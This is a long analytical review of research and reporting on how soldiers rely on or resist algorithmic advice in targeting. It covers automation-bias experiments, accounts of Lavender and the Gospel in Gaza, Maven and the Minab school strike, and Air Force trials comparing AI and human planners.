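To look for automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. They counted how often participants abandoned a first answer to follow wrong advice from the algorithm. Cadets did this in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials in which the advice was right and the error was therefore impossible. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed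 it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets still made the error about half as often as the public, but the 8.3% figure is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often cadets will accept a false identification.

The figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues count a trial as aversion if the participant rejected correct advice from the algorithm. They put the rate at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that the cadets' training had not made them more willing to accept good advice. However, the totals suggest that many of the people counted as averse had no advice to reject.

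The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, 1,180 in all. Four of the nine conditions involved an algorithm, which gives about 524 rounds. The reported total of 516 is so close to this that it must cover all the easy rounds with algorithmic advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The advice would have been right in about half of them, or 258, and the researchers classed 229 of those as aversion. If all 229 were real refusals, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in at least 89% of the 258 rounds, although they had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly. The count much more likely includes cadets who answered "hostile", learned that the algorithm agreed, and so kept their answer.

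A rough correction changes the finding. If cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, they would have agreed with the correct advice in about 199 of the 258 rounds and disagreed in 59. About 30 of the 229 cases would then be true refusals, so cadets would have rejected correct advice about half the time when it contradicted them. The public scored 52% in practice, and the same calculation suggests that they rejected such advice about four times in five. If the time limit had cut the cadets' accuracy to 65%, their rejection rate would be about two-thirds, still lower than the public's.

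These estimates are based on practice scores, and using the real first answers could change them considerably in either direction. But the similar rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse. Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would show less aversion and treated the result as evidence against the prediction, but it may have been correct. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

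Other researchers avoid the problem by counting only disagreements. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on people who receive advice from several AI systems, measures how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's correct one, and how often people who start with a correct answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Someone who never changes her mind would be easy to identify, because she would score zero on the first measure and 100% on the second.

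The West Point experiment also compared algorithmic and human advisers directly, and the cadets showed no clear aversion to algorithms. They changed their answer in 6.5% of rounds with an algorithm and 6.1% with a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. The adviser's stated level of testing mattered more, with cadets changing their answer in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The paper gives two conflicting sets of overall switching rates: 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in a summary of the data, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the discussion. Cadets switched a little over half as often as the public in both sets, but the true rates remain unclear.

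Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI education made the cadets more careful, but accept that they can't prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline, but the researchers did not train anybody. They compared people who had applied to a military academy and been admitted with people who had not.

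The groups differed in other ways. A practice score of 52% on a question with two possible answers is little better than chance, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores in their statistical model, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less often. The model also allowed for AI background, which made no detectable difference. This weakens the case that knowledge of AI helped the cadets resist wrong advice, though a short questionnaire may have missed what they had learned.

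The two groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on the year and that most people still know little about AI. The first point is convincing for the task itself, but less so for how people respond to the advice, because in those three years many people used chatbots for the first time and saw them make confident-sounding mistakes. Young civilians tested in 2025 might have behaved more like the cadets.

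Cadets are also not yet officers. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Australian trainees and labels on a video

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, gave participants a more direct role in simulated killing. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the gunner of a remote weapon that protected a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger came into view near the team. The trainee could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse, or let the clip run out. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

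The researchers filmed the clips with volunteers. In one series, the stranger held a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, the stranger was a man or a woman and held a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect boxes and labels like those Athena AI produces, and others had no labels. The researchers compared how often trainees made the decision that the law and the rules of engagement required.

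Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference in either series, at higher or lower picture quality. Dobos and colleagues conclude that optimists and pessimists about military AI may both be wrong to assume that soldiers will pay attention to what the software shows them.

However, the experiment had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. In the first series, which had higher picture quality, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, with a standard error of 0.21 on the log-odds scale. This is compatible with correct labels cutting the odds of a right decision by a third or raising them by half, relative to the average across all three label conditions. In the second series, the estimate was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, so the true effect could be much larger. The results are stronger evidence that labels did not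 dominate the trainees' decisions than that the trainees ignored the labels.

In the first series, trainees did much worse when the stranger was holding a camera than when he was holding a rifle. On the usual reading of the model, its estimates imply that at higher picture quality they made the right decision about nine times in ten when he had a rifle but only about three times in ten when he had a camera, meaning they usually shot the man with the camera. In the second series they were right about 95% of the time, so the labels could do little to improve their accuracy.

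Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer the evidence of their own eyes, particularly when the stakes are high. If so, the camera clips show that this preference can lead trainees to shoot a cameraman despite a correct label. But there may be a simpler explanation. The label "camera" identifies the object but not the man's intentions, so a trainee who thought that anyone filming a reconnaissance team was helping the enemy could accept the label and still fire.

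As a further explanation, the researchers note that they had told the trainees the labels might be wrong. The trainees had good reason to heed this warning, because as many labels were wrong as right across the full set of 24 clips. A person who disregarded every label would have done no worse, so disregarding them was not algorithm aversion.

### Why the results differ

The experiments asked for different decisions and counted different things, and this accounts for much of the apparent conflict.

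| Study | Decision | What participants could examine | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | Whether to approve a strike, sometimes with high collateral damage | Information about the target, with more source detail in some cases | Approvals, by source of information |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile | A partly hidden picture | Changed answers |
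| Kahn and colleagues | The same | The same | Changed answers, and whether the advice was right |
| Dobos and colleagues | Whether to shoot a person | A video of the person | Correct decisions |

The evidence participants could see for themselves probably matters most. A cadet can compare a wing with the guide, and a trainee can look at the object in a stranger's hand. Someone who reads that a building is a command post has to rely on the source, so it becomes important who or what the source is. This would explain why the Israelis distinguished between human and machine advice, why they did so less when they could see some source data, and why the cadets were largely indifferent to who was advising them. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the visible evidence within one experiment on soldiers.

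If it is right, an officer's opinion of a system should matter little when the system labels a clear drone image, but a great deal when it scores how likely a man is to belong to an armed group.

People can defer to algorithmic advice when they are unsure what an image shows, although the military studies mostly did not find such deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation that made identification difficult. A robot or on-screen agent then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants reversed their identifications when it disagreed. They did so whether the robot was physically present or only on a screen, and they trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one.

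The stakes also differed between studies. Misidentifying a drawing of an aircraft has no visible victim, while the Australians were targeting a person. Comparing stakes across studies is risky, though, because so much else changed. The Australians, for example, saw the target for themselves and had no human adviser to prefer. The Israeli experiments provide better evidence on the effect of stakes, since the preference for human information grew with collateral damage within the same study.

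Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but the increase was much the same for human and algorithmic advice. This is limited evidence on whether time pressure makes soldiers defer to machines, as many writers expect. Harder rounds could mean less time or a more obscured picture, and the result doesn't separate the two effects. The time limit also applied to identifying the aircraft, before any advice arrived, which is a different kind of pressure from having ninety seconds to consider a recommendation, as an officer might.

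These experiments mainly measure what people did, and attitudes can be a poor guide to that. On a questionnaire about AI, the cadets' average trust score was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public's was 0.59. Yet the cadets changed their answers far less often than the public and were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. Surveys of officers' stated trust, such as the one of nearly a hundred officers in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, therefore do not measure whether officers would follow algorithmic advice.

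The artificial setting limits all the studies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, warns that lay participants may not represent the people who will use a system. It also reports that about a third of the experiments it covers simulated the AI. The military studies have a smaller problem with their participants than with their AI. Shandler and his colleagues built a replica, while the aircraft adviser and the Australian labels only imitated AI. Participants' encounters with the AI were also brief, a weakness that *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, finds in most earlier work on machines and moral choices.

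These tests have largely missed errors of omission, a kind of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not measure such errors, because participants always had an aircraft in front of them and were never asked to find one. In a headquarters, failing to mark an ambulance may be more dangerous than mislabelling a lorry.

The other is complacency after a long run of good advice. In the aircraft test and the Australian clips, the machine was wrong about half the time and participants saw its advice for only a few minutes, so neither experiment tested the consistently accurate aids in Lyell and Coiera's review. A closer test would give officers several hundred files over some weeks, from a system that was right nine times in ten, with contrary evidence a few clicks away. Researchers could then count how many officers were still opening that evidence at the end.

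## How officers used algorithmic targets in Gaza and Iran

Officers in Gaza and Iran worked with algorithmic targets for weeks, under superiors who wanted more targets. No experiment has reproduced those conditions, but the evidence about what the officers did is weaker than experimental evidence. Most of the people who describe the work are anonymous, the armed forces keep their records secret, and outsiders cannot check how often the software was right. The reliability of each claim therefore depends largely on who makes it and what they could see.

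### Six officers' account of Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published an article by Yuval Abraham based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to attack. The officers said a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for them in the rest of the population. Four of the six said it had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the number depended on how high a rating the army required to count someone as an operative.

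In earlier wars, the officers said, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to establish the man's rank, find his address and learn when he was home. After 7 October the army applied this policy to every member of Hamas's military wing, and its staff could no longer build a separate case against each one.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had selected someone or looking at the raw intelligence. Officers still checked that each target was a man, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. They could do this by listening to the person's voice. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He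 also said that the most common mistake arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, which checking for a male voice would not catch.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer and covers only the check on the target. An examination of collateral damage followed, but the officers said that for junior militants the army fixed the number of civilians it was willing to kill, at 15 by one account and 20 by another, and did not weigh each case. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult, and that the army later raised it.

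None of the officers quoted seems to have thought Lavender was infallible. One, who defended it, said that a junior militant did not justify an analyst's time and that the army had to live with the errors. Another objected that its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. B. knew of the 10% error rate. Officers may still have relied on Lavender more than was warranted, but the cause would be a decision about how many wrongful deaths to accept, not a mistaken belief that the machine was right.

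People also expanded the killing without prompting from software. A second system, Where's Daddy?, tracked marked people and alerted an officer when one entered his family's home. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

### The military's denial and the later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF), in its statement to the Guardian, denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike individually, and that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

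The statement about directives describes what analysts should do, so it and the officers' account of what they did can both be accurate if practice departed from the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two versions, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

The military's denial that its software makes predictions is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the commander of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold for an attack, and that people made the final decisions. Ranking people by their likeness to militants is prediction in any ordinary sense of the word.

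In December 2024 the Washington Post published an investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, based on interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems. Three of them said that Lavender scored how likely each person was to belong to a militant group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise the score. This supports the six officers' account, though some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

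The Post's sources gave a more mixed account of the quality of review. Analysts took anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation. The military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm one of Lavender's predictions, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. That person thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work".

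Kahn and colleagues conclude that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They argue that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted, that is, Israel's rules of engagement. They cite Elizabeth Dwoskin, who wrote the Post's investigation, but her article supports the second point better than the first. It describes a review taking three minutes to five hours, which shows that B.'s 20 seconds was not universal, but it also describes checks that sound very like his.

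B. might well agree with them about the commanders. He said that the protocol required him to do no more than skim each file. He added that on days with too few targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Commanders were then accepting less confidence in each target, which has nothing to do with an operator's haste. The lower threshold also made the sample check less relevant, because the 90% applied only to the people Lavender had selected at the time of the check.

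It is still unknown how many reviews took seconds and how many took hours. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

The existence of the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites, is less disputed because the IDF has advertised it. According to the Post, it combines the estimates of hundreds of algorithms. One of them searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vetted each recommendation, and a senior officer then placed it in the "target bank", the military's list of places to attack. This kind of output is easier to check than a score assigned to a person,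 because an analyst can look at a photograph of the fabric. But the photograph doesn't show whether a rocket is there now or who lives next door.

### Reports that did not name their source

Two former senior officials told the Post that the daily intelligence reports for senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from people. A lower-level analyst could open a prediction and see the information behind it, but that detail did not reach senior commanders. One of the officials doubted that even the person who compiled the report knew which findings came from an algorithm.

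A commander who cannot tell which findings come from an algorithm and which from analysts cannot trust one source more than the other, however good her judgement. Suppose that 60 of 100 findings come from an algorithm that is right 90% of the time, and 40 from analysts who are right 70% of the time. Overall, 82 findings are right, so she should give each one 82% confidence. That is too little for the algorithm's findings and too much for the analysts'. She would have the same problem if the analysts were more reliable.

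Without source labels, officers also cannot tell whether two findings that point to the same house corroborate each other, because the second may be an analyst's summary of the algorithm's output. If the record of a strike omits the source, investigators cannot work out which source made more mistakes, and the military would go on using both without learning when to prefer either.

In the experiments on soldiers, participants knew whether a human or a machine was advising them, and the Israelis among them rated the machine lower. These commanders could not make that distinction, and a commander who dislikes algorithmic advice just as much will follow it readily if nobody tells her it is algorithmic.

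### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them. They also cite an earlier exercise in which an Army corps used the same capability with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

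American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) describes bombs that can drop faster than the speed of thought. But the average does not show how long anyone thought, because many teams work at once and staffs can prepare a list of fixed targets for months before a war that their own side starts. Judging the quality of review would require knowing how many people examined each file and when they last updated it.

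On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Klare reports more than 170, mostly pupils. According to GZERO Media, the American military thought it was hitting a nearby naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, probably because of outdated intelligence.

No official findings about the software have been published. Klare relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that a continuing American investigation had found the United States responsible. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that conclusion concerns the attack, not Maven (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The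 Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

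The claim that officers relied too much on AI comes from the press. Newsweek attributes it to reports citing American officials, who also blamed outdated intelligence and warnings that were ignored. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Jagran's *ईरान-अमेरिका युद्ध* (2026), an article in a Hindi daily, goes further and presents over-reliance on AI as the finding of an investigation. GZERO Media, by contrast, warns that people now blame AI when things go wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it.

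Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though he was not reporting the result of an inquiry.

Most of these statements could be true together. If a military database still listed the building as part of the naval base, Maven might have recommended it as a target while working as intended, and an officer might have approved it. Palantir would then be right that the software had not malfunctioned, Bloomberg would be right about the recommendation, and Petraeus would be right about the officer. An analyst who consulted the same database might have made the same mistake.

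The report of ignored warnings matters most to the question of trust. If somebody told the responsible officers that the building was a school and they chose to rely on the system's entry instead, they wrongly trusted the system over a person. If the warning only reached another office, they never compared the two. The Pentagon's interviews may show which of these happened, if either did.

### Why officers who distrust machines might still follow them

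In the Israeli experiments described earlier, military personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on a machine's information than on a human officer's, especially when the strike was expected to kill many civilians. The six officers said the army acted on a machine's information in such cases. Either the experiments or the officers' accounts may be wrong, since the experiments amount to a single study and the officers were not a random sample. But both could also be right.

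Orders can produce reliance without trust. The officers said that their army in effect asked them to treat Lavender's choice of a person as an order. A soldier told the Post that his unit had orders to use a program that estimated how many civilians remained around some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast by the number of people who normally lived in the district, and showed a green light if the result was 25% or less. A district of 10,000 people with 2,000 active phones would therefore get a green light. The method missed anyone whose phone had no power and every child too young to own one. The soldier was stunned by how crude it was, and an experiment would probably have classed him as averse to algorithms, but his unit had to use the program whatever he thought of it.

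An organisation can also teach its members how much to rely on a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two similar American missile-defence systems. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot system, and critics said that its training consisted of rote drills. In 2003 Patriot crews were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in coalition aircraft. In some of the incidents, a person had confirmed the system's wrong identification. The Navy taught crews of its Aegis system that parts of it were prone to fail and that the decision was theirs. An Aegis crew disregarded a correct identification and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. A few accidents cannot prove that training caused the difference, but the comparison is consistent with the view that reliance on a machine depends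 at least as much on the institution as on the person using it.

Orders explain only part of what the officers did. B. said that he trusted the system, and the officer who added 1,200 names to the tracking list was not following an instruction. Quotas may explain the second case better, because superiors who complain when the number of attacks falls can push an officer to find more targets without ordering it.

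Time pressure is the most familiar explanation. Noah Sylvia, quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that an AI-generated list can keep a reviewer with little time from seriously considering a different target or no strike at all. Experiments always offer "do not strike" as an answer, but an officer who chooses it on a busy shift may have to delay the next twenty files and explain why.

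A rough calculation suggests that the army was short of time in Gaza partly by choice, because it wanted so many targets so soon. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked twelve hours a day, they could have spent half an hour on every one of 37,000 names in about five days. If only a quarter of them did this work, it would have taken about three weeks. Half an hour may be too little to establish that a man is a fighter, but it is ninety times as long as 20 seconds. The alert from Where's Daddy? left only a short period in which to attack a man after he came home, but an analyst could have done most of the checks, including whether he belonged to Hamas, days before. The officer who defended Lavender acknowledged this choice when he explained that junior targets were not worth the manpower.

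Officers may also have stopped checking targets carefully because the system seemed reliable. B. said that they checked its work at first, but once they had concluded that it was usually correct, they confirmed only the target's sex. The Patriot system's success in the 1991 Gulf War similarly encouraged crews to trust it twelve years later. Gaza is a poor test of this explanation, however, because the army relaxed its rule at about the same time. To separate the effects of habit and policy, an investigator would need records of how long each officer spent on each file during a period when the rule did not change. Habit would be especially dangerous in this work because an officer who never learns who was in the house can approve many mistaken strikes and still trust the system.

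The remaining explanation is that the experiments differ from the conditions in which the officers worked. A participant says whether he would approve a hypothetical strike, with no superior demanding more targets and no consequences if he refuses. In Gaza, according to the officers, commanders had already decided how far to trust Lavender when they read the result of the sample check and authorised its use for tens of thousands of people. After that, B. was asked to check whether the voice was male, not whether he would have preferred an analyst's opinion of each man.

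If that is right, an army can rely heavily on an algorithm even when most of its officers would distrust it if they had the choice, and the reluctance Israeli personnel showed in an experiment does little to protect people in the target area unless officers have the authority and time to act on it. Of the four explanations, orders and the policies behind them have the strongest support, because the six officers, the Post's sources and Kahn and colleagues all describe rules set by people above the operators.

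### How faster targeting weakens restraint

Shereshevsky and Shany worry that faster software removes a practical limit on how many lawful targets an army attacks, a concern that better review would not address. They think removing this limit is most dangerous where hatred between the two sides has already weakened the moral and pragmatic reasons for holding back.

The proportionality rule does little to replace that limit, because it applies to one attack at a time. In their example, a traditional process finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and a system finds fifty a day. Suppose each attack would kill two civilians, which a commander could reasonably judge not to be excessive. If the force attacks every target, the first process leads to 200 civilian deaths in a year and the second to 36,500, even though each strike in the second campaign is as lawful as one in the first.

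Israel's former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, gave similar figures for the real system. He said that analysts had produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and the machine produced 100 a day. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the target bank ran low after the first bombardment and that the Gospel refilled it, so the campaign could continue without interruption. An officer whom +972 called C. said that nobody minded if an attack on a junior militant fell through, because there were another 36,000. Guided bombs then became scarcer than targets. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets to save the more expensive guided ones, though the IDF says that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and that its aircraft can drop unguided bombs accurately.

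Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, defended speed on humanitarian grounds, telling the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. This could be true against an enemy with a limited number of launchers. It is less convincing when the attacker can add targets by lowering a threshold whenever the list runs out. The war in Gaza had lasted 14 months when the Post published his remark.

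Shereshevsky leaves open whether a state in such a bitter conflict would destroy much less without the software. The officers' accounts contain evidence for both answers. Attacks slowed when they ran short of names, which suggests that the supply of targets did limit the bombing. But one officer described the army emptying and demolishing tower blocks purely as a deterrent, which does not require a list of militants.

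Shereshevsky and Shany consider limiting strikes that rely on such software to high-value targets. In Gaza this would have ruled out strikes on most of the people Lavender marked, since the officers described them as junior. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by moving its fighters deeper among civilians. An army would also have to keep to its definition once a war began. The officers said that after 7 October the Israeli army extended a category it had reserved for senior commanders to every member of Hamas's military wing.

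## Whether algorithms judge targets more accurately than soldiers

An army may adopt an algorithm for its speed, but an officer choosing between its advice and an analyst's needs to know which is right more often. No armed force has published enough to show which is more often right about people on a target list. The evidence is better for easier tasks, such as drafting air strike plans or spotting vehicles in drone footage, and some of it favours the software.

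A fair test would give the algorithm and the analysts the same cases, check both against independently established answers, and use material like what they would face in the war. If the analysts got only the files the software had failed on, they would look worse than they are. If all the footage showed desert in clear weather, the results would be a poor guide to a city in winter. The testers would also have to report separately how often each misses real targets and how often each flags things that are not targets, because a single accuracy figure combines the two.

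### Air Force trials of machine and human plans

The US Air Force has run the most direct public comparisons, in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers build planning tools in about two weeks, and military staff then try them on simulated problems. Breaking Defense reported that after the first trial, in the summer of 2025, the Air Force said the machines' errors were "on par with human error". ExecutiveGov describes crews who worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, so practice may explain some of their improvement.

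In the second trial, the tools chose weapons for targets that somebody had already identified. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people and made recommendations in less than ten seconds. Major General Robert Claude was more guarded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that some of the machine's plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

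A tool that is as accurate as a human staff can still create more work for the officer, because it offers more options to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Henley mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time. If a tool with that error rate offered 300 options, somebody would have to find about 90 faulty ones. If a human staff with the same error rate offered three plans, the officer would have about one bad plan to catch.

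*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third trial, in September 2025, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those by American, Canadian and British personnel. The personnel took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' usual training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified approximations of what staff normally use, and the company behind the winning tool had reformatted it all so the software could read it. The 97% also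 came from the best of several tools, while the 48% describes typical human performance. Choosing the best tool after the trial exaggerates the machines' advantage, because the top scorer would beat the average even if the tools differed only by luck.

These caveats probably don't explain the whole gap. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it under pressure, as a real staff might on the first night of a war. The best software may well be better than people at quickly drafting plans from a prepared set of facts.

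That is little evidence of who identifies targets better, because a plan can have enough fuel, the right bomb and a safe route but still target the wrong house. A larger trial in May 2026 was more relevant, because its tools also identified and categorised objects in the simulation. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund reported faster decisions but gave no error rates, and said the analysis was continuing. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an official account of a two-week trial with Air Force and Space Force staff, has no accuracy figures either.

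### Maven against the analysts

Project Maven, the Pentagon program that later produced the Maven Smart System, began in 2017 with software that looked for objects in drone footage. The figures for its early accuracy are old, but they show that a single figure can mislead. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy after a week of field trials. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) says that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

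The figures may describe different places and versions, but both could be true of the same program. If a video shows 100 vehicles, and the program marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and sheds, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are wrong.

In older tests, analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* how poorly it first coped with snow and tanks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and how engineers retrained it overnight on new images. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. How serious this is depends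 on how many real targets it found in the same area.

An officer should not apply the 60% figure to today's models, since computer vision has improved greatly. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's vision models, lists improved models that "meet or exceed human detection" among the program's successes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes dramatic improvement. Neither source gives an error rate. The measure CSIS calls most striking, about twenty staff matching a cell of two thousand, concerns labour and speed rather than accuracy.

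The analysts' 84% applied only to images they had time to examine. CSIS cites a Maxar executive's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the satellite company's imagery. Without the software, then, nobody would look at most of the images. Kraus describes an American raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

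Detecting more does not always lead to better decisions. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that three farm labourers were inside, going home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If Shabibi's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of object recognition, and the fatal mistake was to treat the vehicle as hostile.

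Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures from the monitoring group Airwars. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

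These numbers weaken the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they do not show that it caused any deaths. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly removed a rule for parts of Somalia requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed (The Intercept, 2020). Kraus adds that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Without a record of which strikes used Maven, nobody can separate its effect from that of the rule change.

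### How people misidentify targets

People also make terrible mistakes without algorithms. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite two that large staffs and elaborate procedures did not prevent: NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, American forces followed a car for about eight hours and then fired on it, believing the driver was carrying explosives for the Islamic State. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

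Maven played no part in that strike. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Nobody has tested this claim, and it is only partly plausible. The inspector general's review found that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch, so software that marks people might have drawn attention to the child. But the original mistake was about the driver's intentions, and a program could have correctly labelled the car and everything he loaded into it without showing that he was harmless.

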